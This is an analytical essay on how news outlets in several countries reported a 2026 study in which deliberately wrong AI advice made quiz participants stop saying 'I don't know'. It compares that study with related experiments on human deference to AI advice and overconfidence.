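DoNews' *研究发现AI建议削弱人类承认“我不知道”的能力* (2026) is a one-paragraph item from China with a disclaimer that an AI model generated it. It is about as accurate as the reports people wrote that day. It names the three universities and gives the usual figures, including the small effect of money. Its mistakes are minor but affect the meaning. The headline says AI advice weakens people's "ability" to admit ignorance, but the researchers argue that people became less willing to do so, not less able. The item also refers to "models such as Step 3.5 Flash", although participants saw advice only from that model, and it mentions that the AI was often wrong without explaining that the researchers intended this.

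In Italy, where two of the authors work, at least two outlets covered the study on 20 July. Orizzonte Scuola, a news site about schools, promised in its headline to reveal why software takes away "the courage" to say "I don't know"; the aggregator Zazoom reproduces the headline in *Intelligenza artificiale e l’inganno della perfezione* (2026). However, the authors left the cause open, and typing "I don't know" into an anonymous survey takes no courage. Pantarei News called the work "an Italian study" in its headline, which appears in Zazoom's *Uno studio italiano rivela come l’IA ci renda meno propensi a dire non lo so* (2026). There is little sign of coverage in German or, despite Marcoccia's post in Paris, in French.

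### A habit that wears away

Hi-News.ru's boldest addition was the claim that "the more often" people turn to AI, the less they exercise the habit of admitting ignorance, with serious consequences over time. Several other outlets made similar claims. In its summary of the Orizzonte Scuola article, Zazoom blamed "daily use" of AI software. PCWPlus was more cautious, ending its Hungarian report with a warning that people "may gradually lose" the habit as confident machine answers spread.

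The single-session experiments can't show any of this, since nobody compared heavy chatbot users with light ones or retested the same people months later.

The results without AI count slightly against the idea that everyday chatbot use wears away the habit of saying "I don't know". The researchers recruited participants online in 2026, so many people in the baseline groups had presumably used chatbots before, yet they still declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions. This is weak evidence, because nobody gave the same questions to a similar group before chatbots existed, and that group might have declined more often.

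Researchers could get better evidence from a simple experiment that gives people an AI for the first six questions and takes it away for the next six. The effect would have outlasted the advice if people went on answering everything, but not if they went back to saying "I don't know" about a third of the time. This would only test whether the effect lasts a few minutes. To learn what years of use do, researchers would have to follow people for much longer.

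### From "deliberately unreliable" to "3x More Stupid"

On 21 July RT en Español, the Spanish-language service of the Russian state broadcaster, published *La trampa de confiar en las respuestas de IA* (2026). Its subheading calls the model "deliberately unreliable", so even someone skimming the article would notice the most important fact about the study's design. But the article wrongly presents 44% and 3% as shares of participants, as TechRadar also did.

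Under the heading "Another threat from AI", RT en Español then reported that about 200 experts had warned of large-scale job losses and that Microsoft was cutting some 4,800 jobs. The article acknowledges that Microsoft had denied AI was replacing those workers. This material is unrelated to how people answer questions about films, but including it makes the study one item in a list of dangers.

Two reports from 22 July used much the same material in very different ways. Hungary's PCWPlus was more thorough than The Next Web or TechRadar had been. It named the three authors and gave the number of experiments and participants. In its headline, it blamed "wrong AI advice" rather than AI advice in general. It avoided most of the confusion between experiments, attributing the fall from 44% to 3% to one experiment and the accuracy figures to the combined results of the experiments without money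 at stake. It also reported the result of Study 4, in which the advice appeared automatically.

PCWPlus also reported the main limitations stated in the paper. However, its article moves from the combined accuracy figures to the confidence ratings with the word "meanwhile", although only Study 2 collected ratings. It also suggests that language models in general make up answers to these questions, although the leading models were often correct, according to the paper.

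In Pakistan, ProPakistani ran the headline *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident*. "Stupid" describes a lasting trait, but participants were randomly assigned, so the two groups were presumably equally intelligent. Those with AI scored lower because they followed bad advice.

The article is more measured than its headline. It begins by saying that AI advice "can make" people less willing to admit uncertainty, and it corrects Capraro's "twice as confident" to "more than doubled" without noting the change. ProPakistani cited the paper's abstract for the sample size. It also looked up the earlier research by Shaw and Nave at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. The Next Web had reported only that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. ProPakistani gave acceptance rates of 79.8% for wrong advice and 92.7% for right advice, from 1,372 participants.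 The second figure is useful because it shows that people could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

ProPakistani introduced a new error when it reworded The Next Web's article. The Next Web had written that some participants who would have been right on their own "asked the AI and became wrong". ProPakistani wrote that they "changed their answers after asking the AI", but no participant gave an answer before seeing the advice. The new wording describes a stronger finding, that people abandoned an answer they had already committed to.

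### Later coverage

By the end of July, the study had become a starting point for broader comment. In *Intelligenza artificiale, sparisce il “non lo so”*, published on the Italian site TecnoAndroid on 26 July, Dosi (2026) wrote that "I don't know" is "slowly disappearing from conversations", although the study recorded no conversations. Dosi named the study's three authors and their universities, and reasonably rounded the number of participants to 3,100. The article's search-engine description repeats the mistake of treating the fall from 44% to 3% as a fall in the number of people who admit ignorance.

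Three days later the Romanian news site HotNews published an opinion piece, *Chatboturile AI au un efect periculos, dar pe care nici nu-l realizăm* (Dumitrescu, 2026). Dumitrescu opens by saying that knowing when we don't know is one of our important cognitive abilities, and that admitting it is no sign of ignorance. Dumitrescu then uses the study to support a view about how people should think. This is a fair use of research, and readers can expect an argument from the "Opinions" label. The piece also describes the finding with suitable caution, as something the study "suggests".

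The full headline is less careful, claiming that chatbots have a dangerous effect and "no longer let us" say "I don't know". Participants in the study could decline to answer questions, and some did.

On 8 September, La Repubblica published *Se l'IA cancella tutti i dubbi e smettiamo di dire "non so"* ("If AI erases all doubts and we stop saying 'I don't know'"). The headline would suit the study, but the subheading only describes doubts as "an open door" and not a defect to correct. The resemblance may mean the idea had entered general debate in Italy, but it doesn't show that the newspaper was reporting on the study.

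HuffPost Greece returned to the subject on 13 September. In *Πόσο δύσκολο είναι να πούμε απλά «δεν ξέρω» στην εποχή της AI* ("How hard it is to simply say 'I don't know' in the age of AI"), Orfanidou (2026) combines the July study with other research. A box above the article lists AI-generated key points, with a warning that such summaries may contain inaccuracies or omissions.

According to the first point in the box, "recent studies" show that AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance. Marcoccia and colleagues wrote that nobody had tested this before, so the summary seems to present one new result as an established finding. Another point, that AI shifts people's effort from solving problems to checking the results, must come from other research, since the July study didn't measure effort.

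According to the same point in the box, the effect occurs "even when" the AI's answers are wrong. TecnoAndroid and ProPakistani used similar wording, and all three could have taken it from the paper's title. The phrase is misleading because it implies that the researchers also saw the effect with good advice.

### Who drew on whom

RT en Español and Hi-News.ru link to their source, The Next Web, and Hi-News.ru also repeats that article's closing material on Google and Common Sense Media. ProPakistani covers the same points as The Next Web in nearly the same order, and its sentence about participants who "would have answered correctly on their own" matches The Next Web's almost word for word up to the error described above.

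The other reports probably did not all arrive at their figures independently. The paper gives accuracy without AI as 27.5%, which most people would round to 28%, but The Next Web, RedUSERS, Hi-News.ru, DoNews, RT en Español, ProPakistani and the OECD's monitor all give 27%. They also all use 44% and 3% for declining, although the paper has eight comparisons between people with and without AI to choose from (one each from Studies 1a and 1b and two from each of the other three).

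The Register may be the common source. A social media post, *Using #AI makes people less likely to be correct*, links to The Register's article of 19 July and lists the same accuracy and confidence figures, as well as the "twice as confident" remark that The Next Web attributes to Capraro. If the post summarizes the article fairly, The Register had this material on the first day. It could have got the figures from Capraro, whose own data might show slightly less than 27.5%.

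Another sign of The Register's influence is that RedUSERS, DoNews and TechRadar all called for more education about AI, while The Next Web did not. RedUSERS and DoNews can't have taken the idea from TechRadar, because both seem to have published first. RedUSERS published at 11:32 GMT on 20 July, DoNews at 12:45 (assuming its timestamp is in Chinese time) and TechRadar, which credits The Register, at 13:05. RedUSERS therefore probably relied on The Register too, although its only link to the study goes to the preprint.

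PCWPlus clearly used the paper. It keeps the decimals in the figures, and its three example questions are those in the paper's introduction, in the same order. It translates the title of *Bend It Like Beckham* into Hungarian but gives the title of the Italian film *Like a Cat on a Highway* in English, as the paper does. Its explanation that the researchers weren't trying to measure the general accuracy of AI is close to a translation of a sentence in the paper. However, its headline is so similar to The Next Web's that PCWPlus may have found the study there and then read the paper.

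There are only faint hints of which sources HotNews and TecnoAndroid used. HotNews lists the universities in the same order as The Next Web, with Capraro's first, while TecnoAndroid lists the authors in the same order as the paper.

| Report | Authors named | Five experiments | Number of participants | AI chosen to be wrong | Called a preprint or unreviewed | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
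| RedUSERS, 20 July | None | Yes | No | Yes | No, but links to it | The Register |
| Hi-News.ru, 20 July | Capraro | No | No | Yes | No | The Next Web |
| DoNews, 20 July | None | No | No | No | No | The Register |
| RT en Español, 21 July | Capraro | No | No | Yes | No | The Next Web |
| PCWPlus, 22 July | All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The paper |
| ProPakistani, 22 July | All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The Next Web and the abstract |

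The two outlets that seem to have read at least the paper's abstract were also the only ones to give the number of participants, though ProPakistani's headline still lacked restraint. None of the six outlets seems to have interviewed an author. Only RT en Español quoted Capraro directly, using a remark that The Next Web had already published.

### How a film quiz became an "AI incident"

The OECD's monitor listed the study on 19 July. The monitor keeps a public record of harms involving AI and groups news articles under each case. AI generated both the entry's summary and the paragraph explaining why the case belongs in the monitor.

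Every case also gets labels. This one has "psychological" for the type of harm, "consumers" for the people affected and "education and training" for the industry. Its severity is "AI incident". The monitor's other category, "hazard", broadly means something that could cause harm but hasn't yet.

According to the explanation, the study qualifies as an incident because relying too much on an AI system diminished participants' critical thinking, which is "direct harm to human cognitive health."

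Participants relied on bad advice, but the claim about critical thinking, like TechRadar's, goes beyond what the quiz measured. The further claim about health has even less support, because wrongly believing that Asenath kept a monkey is not a psychological injury.

The labels don't fit well either. The people affected were paid volunteers in a study, and the questions had nothing to do with schools. The label "Education and training" may come from the remarks about children and students in news reports. The date is that of the press coverage, which came after the researchers had finished their experiments and written them up.

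There is a reasonable case for including the study in some form. People who trust a wrong answer usually don't know it is wrong, so this kind of harm seldom makes the news. A monitor that relies on news would miss almost all of it unless it also covered research. If people respond to ordinary chatbots as they did to Step 3.5 Flash, many could be making mistakes that will never appear in an incident report. Labeling the study a "hazard" would have conveyed that possibility without claiming that the harm had already happened.

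An experiment in which researchers deliberately supplied bad advice adds one to the monitor's count of incidents, just as a real accident does. If the monitor treats other studies the same way, its count will rise whenever researchers publish more about AI or journalists take more interest in their work, even if AI is doing no more harm than before. Anyone using the count to judge whether harm from AI is growing would first have to remove the experiments.

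## Whether the finding holds when the AI is usually right

Many headline writers blamed AI advice in general, but Marcoccia and colleagues had picked questions that their model nearly always got wrong. An obvious objection is that they built the fall in accuracy into the experiment, because people who use mostly wrong answers will mostly be wrong.

The objection is also that nobody told participants the AI was unreliable, and they got no feedback during the quiz that could have revealed it, so they had to rely on what they already believed about AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) measured such beliefs by asking people to estimate how many of 12 trivia questions they had got right, and how many another person or an AI would get right. People with no information about the other person's or AI's record expected other humans to do better than themselves, and AI to do much better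 than other humans.

By July 2026 it was reasonable to believe that a chatbot would usually be right, even about these six questions. Of the 18 replies from the three leading chatbots in the study's supplement, 13 (72%) were right, or 14 (78%) if Claude's answer naming the wrong model of Toyota counts as right. Participants who had the AI and no money at stake rated their confidence at 76 out of 100. That was far too high for Step 3.5 Flash's answers, but about right for a leading chatbot's. Although the close match is partly luck, since each model answered each question only once, it suggests that these participants weren't gullible.

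### What the authors' reply rules out

Marcoccia and colleagues anticipated part of this, arguing that because the advice was bad, the drop in judgment suspension "cannot be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool".

That is true, because the tool wasn't reliable. But whether delegating was sensible depends on what people had reason to believe at the time. Someone who trusts a station clock that stopped an hour ago may miss a train, but looking at the clock was still sensible. The researchers controlled how following the advice would turn out and gave participants no reason to expect that outcome.

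Their design does rule out another explanation, that people accepted the answers because they recognised them as correct. Someone who reads "milkmaid braids" may suddenly remember the film, and then doesn't need to say "I don't know". That can't have happened often with the boar or the falcon. The study therefore shows that people will commit to an answer they haven't recognised, whether or not they were right to trust its source.

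The reply is most convincing for people who knew something about the films, since a person who remembers red and white shirts has a reason to doubt a chatbot's answer of blue. But most people who gave up a right answer for the AI's were probably unsure of it, because average confidence without AI was only about 30 out of 100. Someone who gives their own memory a 30% chance of being right and the chatbot a 75% chance should switch. Switching would be harder to defend for people who were sure of their answer, but the averages don't show how many of them switched.

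*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) tested what happens when people learn how good an AI is. Participants read game show transcripts and tried to spot the lies. When they had a poor AI adviser and didn't know how good it was, they did worse than they could have done alone. They recovered once they learned how well it performed. A good adviser helped them whether or not they knew its performance. The result supports the objection, because people used the missing information when they had it.

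### What the response to money adds

In Studies 2 to 4, participants with money at stake asked for advice less often and got more answers right, although the payments gave them no information about the AI's reliability. Money should have made no difference if people were already weighing the advice as carefully as they could, so some of the deference in the other groups came from a lack of effort rather than from good reasons to trust the AI.

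Some of the paid participants may have looked up the answers. But people without AI could have looked them up too, and paying them didn't improve their accuracy in Studies 3 and 4. It seems more likely that people with AI fell back on what they remembered.

Most of the gap in accuracy remained, which the authors take as a sign that people have a strong tendency to defer to AI. But ordinary mistaken trust would produce the same result, because people can think harder for money and still not know that the AI is wrong about nine times in ten.

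### When the AI was right half the time

The closest comparison is *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), by the Wharton researchers who coined the term "cognitive surrender". It reported three experiments with 1,372 people, who each tried to solve seven puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

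Participants with AI could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. The first experiment had 359 participants, 121 of them without AI.

| First experiment | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
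| AI available and set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. If it was right half the time, those with access solved about 51% overall, slightly more than those without. Their confidence rose more, from 65 to 77 out of 100. Confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by about 20 points without AI and 26 with it. Mixed advice also made people more overconfident, but by much less than in the July study, where the gap went from 2 points to 66.

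ProPakistani reported that people accepted wrong advice 79.8% of the time. That figure comes only from the 238 people with AI in this first experiment. It also overstates the chatbot's influence, because the wrong advice was always the tempting answer, which many people would have given anyway. People without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and wrong advice raised this to about 69%.

In one respect, these results are more worrying than those of the film quiz, because people who accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle could have caught the mistake. Anyone can check the bat-and-ball puzzle by adding up the prices, but participants in the July study could check the colour of a turtle only against their memory.

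Shaw and Nave distinguish this uncritical acceptance, or cognitive surrender, from cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool as part of their own reasoning, as they might use a calculator. But they measured both by the answers people gave after consulting the chatbot when it was wrong. Following the wrong advice counted as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle counted as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73% of these cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the rest, people rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong. Someone who read a bad explanation carefully and found it convincing was therefore counted as surrendering. The measure left out people who copied a right answer without reading the explanation.

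Six months before the July study came out, Shaw and Nave accepted the objection's central point. They described cognitive surrender as "not inherently irrational", since it can be best to defer to a system that performs better.

Their third experiment, with 450 people, added payment and feedback, which the July study lacked. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out after every puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and were also slightly more likely to accept right advice. The feedback probably explains much of this, because payment alone couldn't show participants when the chatbot was wrong. But the same people got both, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

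Feedback didn't fully protect participants from wrong advice. They solved 64% of puzzles without AI, but only 46% when the chatbot was set to be wrong.

### When AI raised scores and overconfidence

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Aalto University in Finland, used an ordinary chatbot with no planted errors. In the first experiment, 246 people answered 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the American law school entrance exam. They had to send ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least one message about each problem.

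Participants using AI got about 13 problems right, three more than people in an earlier study who had worked without it, but they overestimated their scores by four points. A second experiment, with 452 people, found the same pattern. It included a group without AI, and participants earned money for judging their own performance accurately. People who knew more about AI were more confident but worse at judging how they had done.

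According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely sent more than one message per question. They often pasted in the problem and accepted the reply.

AI can therefore improve people's answers and still leave them overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a wider review of research. However, the overestimate of 4 points out of 20 is much smaller than the gap in the July study. ChatGPT probably didn't cause all of that overestimate, since people also tend to overrate themselves without AI.

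The gap also depends on the model. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) documents a language model that answered every question on an official LSAT correctly. A person who copied its answers and guessed a score of 17 would be underconfident. Participants in the Aalto study may have been overconfident mainly because they expected too much of GPT-4o, just as the July participants expected too much of Step 3.5 Flash.

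### When people used good advice too little

A paper from Capraro's university describes the opposite problem. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 89 people for *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Communications Psychology published the paper in May, and the university issued a press release about it on 29 July, ten days after the first reports of the film quiz.

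Participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second, marked the direction in which some of them were moving, and rated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence and gave a final answer. After each round, they learned the true direction. Each participant did 54 rounds with each of seven advisers. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and another was 20 points less accurate. Others differed in their stated confidence or in how well it matched their accuracy.

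The researchers measured an adviser's influence by dividing how far the participant's answer moved by the initial distance between the participant's answer and the adviser's. If the participant first chose 40 degrees, the adviser chose 60 and the participant's final answer was 45, the influence was 5/20, or 0.25. They then compared this with the best possible influence given the same information, which they calculated with a statistical model.

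The advice improved people's accuracy, but by less than it could have, because they gave their own judgment too much weight. They missed out on the most accuracy when the adviser was best. They still relied too much on themselves in the second experiment, even though the researchers told them how accurate they and the adviser were. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares this to accepting that an expert knows more in general but deciding, a little too often, that this case is an exception.

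In the August experiment from Decision Support Systems that Salvador described, people also resisted advice, and conflicting AI advice lowered their confidence. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School had participants talk briefly with another player and decide how much money to give that player. Participants then predicted how much the other player had given in return and rated their confidence. Next they saw an estimate, supposedly from an AI, that the researchers had set above or below their prediction.

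Among participants whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of those who were unsure moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those who were sure. Every participant received advice, so the experiment can't show how much confidence would have fallen if people had reconsidered without it.

### Why the results differ

| Experiments | Quality of the advice | Own answer first? | Main result |
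|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Almost always wrong | No | Less accurate, much more confident |
| Shaw and Nave | Right or wrong at random | No | Accuracy followed the AI's, confidence rose |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Ordinary GPT-4o | No | Higher scores, which people overestimated |
| Zonca and colleagues | From worse to better than the participant | Yes | More accurate, but good advice underused |
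| Soleimanof and Neufeld | Set above or below the participant's prediction | Yes | Less confident |

The clearest difference is whether people gave their own answer first. This can't be the whole explanation, because the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments also answered first. Many of them still deferred to the AI, most often when they felt least sure.

How sure people feel may therefore matter more than the order. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* summarises earlier research which suggests that people who trust their own knowledge may be less inclined to use AI, even when it is demonstrably reliable. Participants in the dots experiment had just seen the evidence for themselves, while most people in the film quiz had little to base their answers on.

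The two studies measured confidence differently, which may also explain why it rose in the July study and fell in the August one. Marcoccia and colleagues compared separate groups, and the group without AI had little confidence. Soleimanof and Neufeld measured the same people before and after the advice, so a person who started with a firm opinion could become less confident.

The form of the advice may have contributed. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence tends to move towards the confidence an AI expresses, but less so when they immediately learn whether their decisions were correct. In the film quiz, the advice was unhedged and participants got no feedback, which should have kept their confidence high.

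### How accurate the AI has to be

A simple calculation shows when copying an AI's answers is better than working alone. Suppose a person working alone on 100 questions would get 27 right, get 32 wrong and decline 41, like the average participant in Study 3 with money at stake. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and "I don't know" scores nothing. The AI is right on a share *p* of the questions, and the person copies either all its answers or none.

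Copying earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points per question on average, and working alone earns 0.27 − 0.32*L*. Copying is better when

*p* > (0.27 + 0.68*L*) / (1 + *L*)

The person could also decline every question and score zero. Copying the AI scores better than that on average if the AI's accuracy is above *L*/(1 + *L*), the same threshold as for guessing on a test.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed to beat working alone | Accuracy needed to beat always declining |
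|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | Any above 0% |
| 1 (the July rule) | 47.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 58% | 75% |
| 9 | 64% | 90% |

The AI's accuracy has to exceed the higher figure in each row. The middle column assumes that people don't become more careful as mistakes get more serious, so its figures are probably too low in the last two rows. Step 3.5 Flash, which was right at most 11% of the time, is not accurate enough in any row. A chatbot that answers five out of six questions correctly is accurate enough in every row but the last.

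Wrong advice can easily do more harm than right advice does good. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* says early research on decision aids often found this, and describes flight simulations in which faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions.

The experiments by Shaw and Nave allow a similar estimate for people who could choose when to consult the AI. In the first experiment, access would have improved average accuracy if the chatbot had been right more than about 36% of the time. In the third, the threshold was about 31% for people offered neither money nor feedback and 53% for those offered both, who solved more puzzles alone and so had more correct answers to lose. These estimates assume that people would treat each reply the same way however reliable the chatbot was overall.

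Even above the threshold, copying everything is rarely the best policy. Suppose the person knows 20 of the 100 answers. With an AI that is right 90% of the time on any question, copying everything gives 90 correct answers, while keeping the 20 and copying the rest gives 92. With an AI that is right 10% of the time, the totals are 10 and 28, so copying everything loses 18 correct answers instead of 2. The July study measured the harm from deference in conditions close to the 10% case.

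A less accurate AI can be more useful if it shows which of its answers are reliable. If an AI is right on 70 of 100 questions but gives no sign of which, copying all its answers earns 40 points under the July rule. If another is right on only 60 but marks 50 of its answers as reliable, and 48 of those are right, copying only those 50 and declining the rest earns 46 points. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) confirmed in an experiment that people make better decisions when an AI's confidence is a better guide to whether it is right.

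### Would people still say "I don't know"?

None of the four comparison studies tested this, but the July results suggest that people would still rarely say "I don't know" if the AI were usually right, and that their answers would be more accurate. Most participants couldn't tell that the advice was wrong, so the errors can't be why they stopped saying "I don't know". They would probably have said it just as rarely if the researchers had shown them GPT-5.5's replies instead. Some would have been even more willing to answer, because a correct reply would have matched a faint memory of the film. Shaw and Nave's participants likewise accepted correct advice more often than wrong advice.

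A chatbot that is right 90% of the time still gives ten wrong answers in every 100, and a user who can't spot them is in much the same position as the July participants. Users may catch fewer of these errors as they gain experience, since people tend to check automated systems less as they come to trust them.

Researchers could test how much of the effect in the July study came from trust by repeating the quiz and telling some participants how often the AI was right. If people who knew it was usually wrong went back to saying "I don't know", misplaced trust would explain most of the result. If they kept answering, having an answer on the screen would seem to be enough to produce the effect.
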